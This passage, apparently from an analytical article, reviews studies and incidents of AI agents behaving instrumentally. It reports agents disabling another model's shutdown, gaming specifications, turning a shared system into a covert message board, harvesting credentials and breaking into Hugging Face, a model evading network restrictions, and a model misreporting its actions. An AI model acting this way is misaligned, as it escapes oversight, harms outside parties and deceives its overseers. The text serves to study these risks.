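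Clear instructions are easy to give, and they worked, but their success depended on the wording. When the DeepMind researchers tried the clarified instructions that Palisade had written, those worked less well than their own. Few people who ask an agent to tidy up a spreadsheet will think to add a sentence about shutdown. Even a perfect record over 1,000 runs doesn't rule out rare failures, because a model that resisted once in every 1,000 runs on average would still have about a 37% chance of passing such a test.

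Thorstad adds that the maths task involved no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He considers the result weak evidence that future models would resist if people urgently explained that a catastrophe was coming. That seems right, though the result is better evidence of how an agent would behave if someone tried to interrupt it halfway through a payroll run without explaining why.

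### Protecting another model

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models could interfere with another model's shutdown. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of friendly interactions with the other model.

Imitation seems the likeliest explanation, because the behaviour most resembles loyalty to a colleague, which is common in human writing. It wasn't self-preservation, since nothing here protected Gemini 3 Flash itself. It also doesn't look like ordinary pursuit of a task, unless the other model's work was useful for that task. Repeating the trials with a peer that had been unfriendly but could help with the task, and with a friendly peer that could not, would show whether friendliness or usefulness made the difference.

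According to Fortune, a Google DeepMind team found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once researchers removed language that stressed the importance of their goals, and that businesses almost never use such language in their instructions. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers say they didn't use it in their experiment either, so avoiding it may remove one cause of such behaviour but leave another. If two agents ran a company's payments and one began to make mistakes, the owners would want to be able to stop it without the other interfering.

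### How often agents do this in ordinary work

These experiments put a model in a situation where misbehaving was an obvious option. Researchers have built larger sets of tests to find out how common such behaviour is. One set, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios in six categories: avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-replication, avoiding monitoring, pretending to share people's aims, and deception. A second model judges whether each response contains the kind of reasoning being tested for.

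Such scores depend partly on the wording of the request. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures this by adding one of two short endings to each scenario. One tells the model to put uninterrupted completion of its objective first and keep control of the resources it needs, while the other forbids deception and resistance to shutdown. The difference between the two scores indicates how easily a few words can steer the model. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which applies the same 76 scenarios to models at different stages of training, cautions that such a response does not establish that the model has a corresponding inner goal or that the behaviour would continue in other situations.

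Watching agents act is more informative. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents realistic computer tasks and recorded whether the agents disobeyed an instruction when doing so would better serve certain goals. They kept the stakes low so that the agents would be less likely to suspect a test or play a dramatic role. Across eight versions of the tests, they varied factors such as how clear the instructions were, whether anyone was monitoring the agent, how useful the forbidden action was, and whether an honest route was available. After adjustment, they found that agents disobeyed in this way in 86 of 1,680 samples (5.1%).

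This undramatic scenario provides the test that the role-play explanation needs. The behaviour became uncommon but did not vanish, so imitation of thrillers probably does not fully explain it. But a rate of 5.1% is also far from the universal drive that some writers expected.

Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, found even less power-seeking. They put models in charge of a simulated computer system and looked for self-preservation, growing autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and concealment that went beyond what the job needed. After correcting for mistakes by the model that graded the results, they estimated rates between 0% and about 5%, depending on the model tested. When they explicitly told the models to seek power, as a control, their method detected it every time. This suggests the test can catch obvious power-seeking, though it might miss subtle cases.

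Two other problems, *specification gaming* and resistance to goal changes, were more pronounced. In specification gaming, an agent satisfies the wording of a task without doing what people meant. Resisting goal changes is on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, so Azarm and Wei's results don't all count against him. An office manager who changed an agent's instructions halfway through a job might find it still following the old ones, even if the agent never tried to acquire anything.

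We can't use these percentages to predict how often an agent will misbehave at work. The researchers chose situations in which breaking a rule might help, and many real tasks give an agent no reason to break one. But an agent in real use may work for days on a problem it cannot solve, and short tests rarely include that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on hacking exercises, each in its own closed environment. An agent had to retrieve hidden data by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. Some of the exercises were impossible because the weakness didn't give access to the data, though the people who had written them didn't know this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists 198 exercises, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved. These accounted for 93% of the exercises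 that agents later discussed with one another.

AI agents working on a set of exercises should not have been able to communicate with each other, but agents that got stuck noticed traces of others in a shared system and turned it into a message board. OpenAI invited three outside investigators to examine what happened next. Two were from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their exercises.

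The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data for any exercise. But they had read a paper about the exercises and expected the scorer to check their records and reject data obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

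#### Self-preservation

In some ways, the agents acted against their own interests. Several ran experiments they thought might ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Some of the volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget, so that the newcomer could take over the research.

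Bostrom allowed for this when he wrote that an agent may have little reason to protect itself if something else will pursue the same goal. But there is a simpler explanation for some of the sacrifices. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own scores by seeing the hidden data too early, and at least one recruiter used this to persuade them. An agent that thinks it has already failed gives up very little by taking a risk. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether agents that still expected to pass were equally willing to volunteer.

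#### Resource acquisition

The evidence here is stronger. The agents collected login details, gained control of other computers and obtained administrator rights. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped considering what would help with their own exercises and sought access and information that might be useful to the group. No one had told them to do this, and it closely resembles Omohundro's prediction about the chess robot.

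However, the agents seem to have wanted these things as means to other ends. Their larger projects were attempts to fool the scorer, and one of the main coordinators appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when it turned out to be unrelated to the exercises. A direct test would be to tell similar agents that the scorer checks nothing. If they submit their answers and stop, they want access only for the score. If they keep collecting access, training might have led them to pursue it for its own sake.

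METR has proposed tests of this general kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. The investigators couldn't run these tests on the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away.

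#### Over-zealous pursuit of a task

This explains most of what happened, but unlike in the maths test, the agents in the hacking exercises were told clearly which weakness to use and warned that other approaches would fail. Many also recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, and joined in anyway, so unclear instructions can't be the main reason they did.

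The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board in the hours before the attack took part in the attack.

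Training seems to have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools to earn rewards, and that the training had reinforced this. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messages came from training that taught agents to work together. Developers had therefore unintentionally rewarded some of these habits, much like the habit of collecting keys in the game with the chests.

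This behavior fits *The Hot Mess of AI*, since the agents got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. But inconsistency is less of a protection when hundreds of agents share their results. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts at the same question reduces variance, though they thought this would often be impractical for agents acting in the world, because they can't undo their actions. Sharing results on the message board worked nearly as well as averaging, because most attempts could fail as long as one agent succeeded and told the others.

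The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge that they can't rule out that it misled them. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. OpenAI found that similar agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when it gave them the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. This improvement depends on people using those protections, and OpenAI hadn't used them in July.

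### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The UK's AISI tested whether it would carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which involve tampering with software that other people will install. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely to do this than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI stressed that the tests were simulations and involved no attacks on real systems.

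OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, describing the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

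Both findings can be true, because ordinary programming rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone, while a hacking exercise gives it a reason and the tools, and primes it to attack. A model could become more obedient in everyday work and also more likely to carry out a forbidden attack when its job is to attack. It could also be better at hacking, and so complete attacks that Sol would have failed to complete. Comparing how often each model attempts an attack, as well as how often it succeeds, would show how much of the change is in what the models try to do.

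AISI's finding contains no evidence of self-preservation. A successful supply-chain attack gives an agent access to more computers, which is a form of resource acquisition, but the agent may have used that access only to reach its assigned target. Researchers could test whether an agent wants the access itself by providing a permitted route that is just as quick, since an agent that wanted only to finish the task would then have little reason to attack anyone else. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributed the earlier incidents in its live-internet tests to persistent pursuit of an assigned objective, and Anthropic likewise found no sign of a separate goal in the incidents it disclosed in July.

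### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

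According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to find a balance between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its limits. Customers want an agent to keep trying when a website is down or a file is missing, but not when it is refused permission.

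Over-zealous pursuit of a task again fits best of the three possibilities. Digital Trends reports that the model sometimes used outside tools and services when this could be unsafe, but does not report that the model tried to keep them for later. The reports also do not describe any attempt to avoid shutdown.

The model's inaccurate accounts of its work are harder to interpret. A model might hide a forbidden step to avoid objections, or it might be bad at describing long tasks. OpenAI could check whether the errors cluster around forbidden actions. If the model misreported harmless steps just as often, poor reporting would be the better explanation. If it misreported only the forbidden steps, it would be concealing them, whether it had planned to or training had rewarded such reports.

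According to Mint, another OpenAI model had recently got around its network restrictions during training. On 20 September, it contacted a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. A monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. People need accurate reports of what an agent has done to respond that quickly.

OpenAI acted as what Boudry and Friederich call a breeder when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that worked hard but did not stay within its limits. The company gave up a product launch to do so, which is some evidence that commercial competition doesn't always favour the more dangerous system. But it could reject the model only because its testers noticed that the model's account of its work was wrong, and they might not have noticed if the model had been better at deception.
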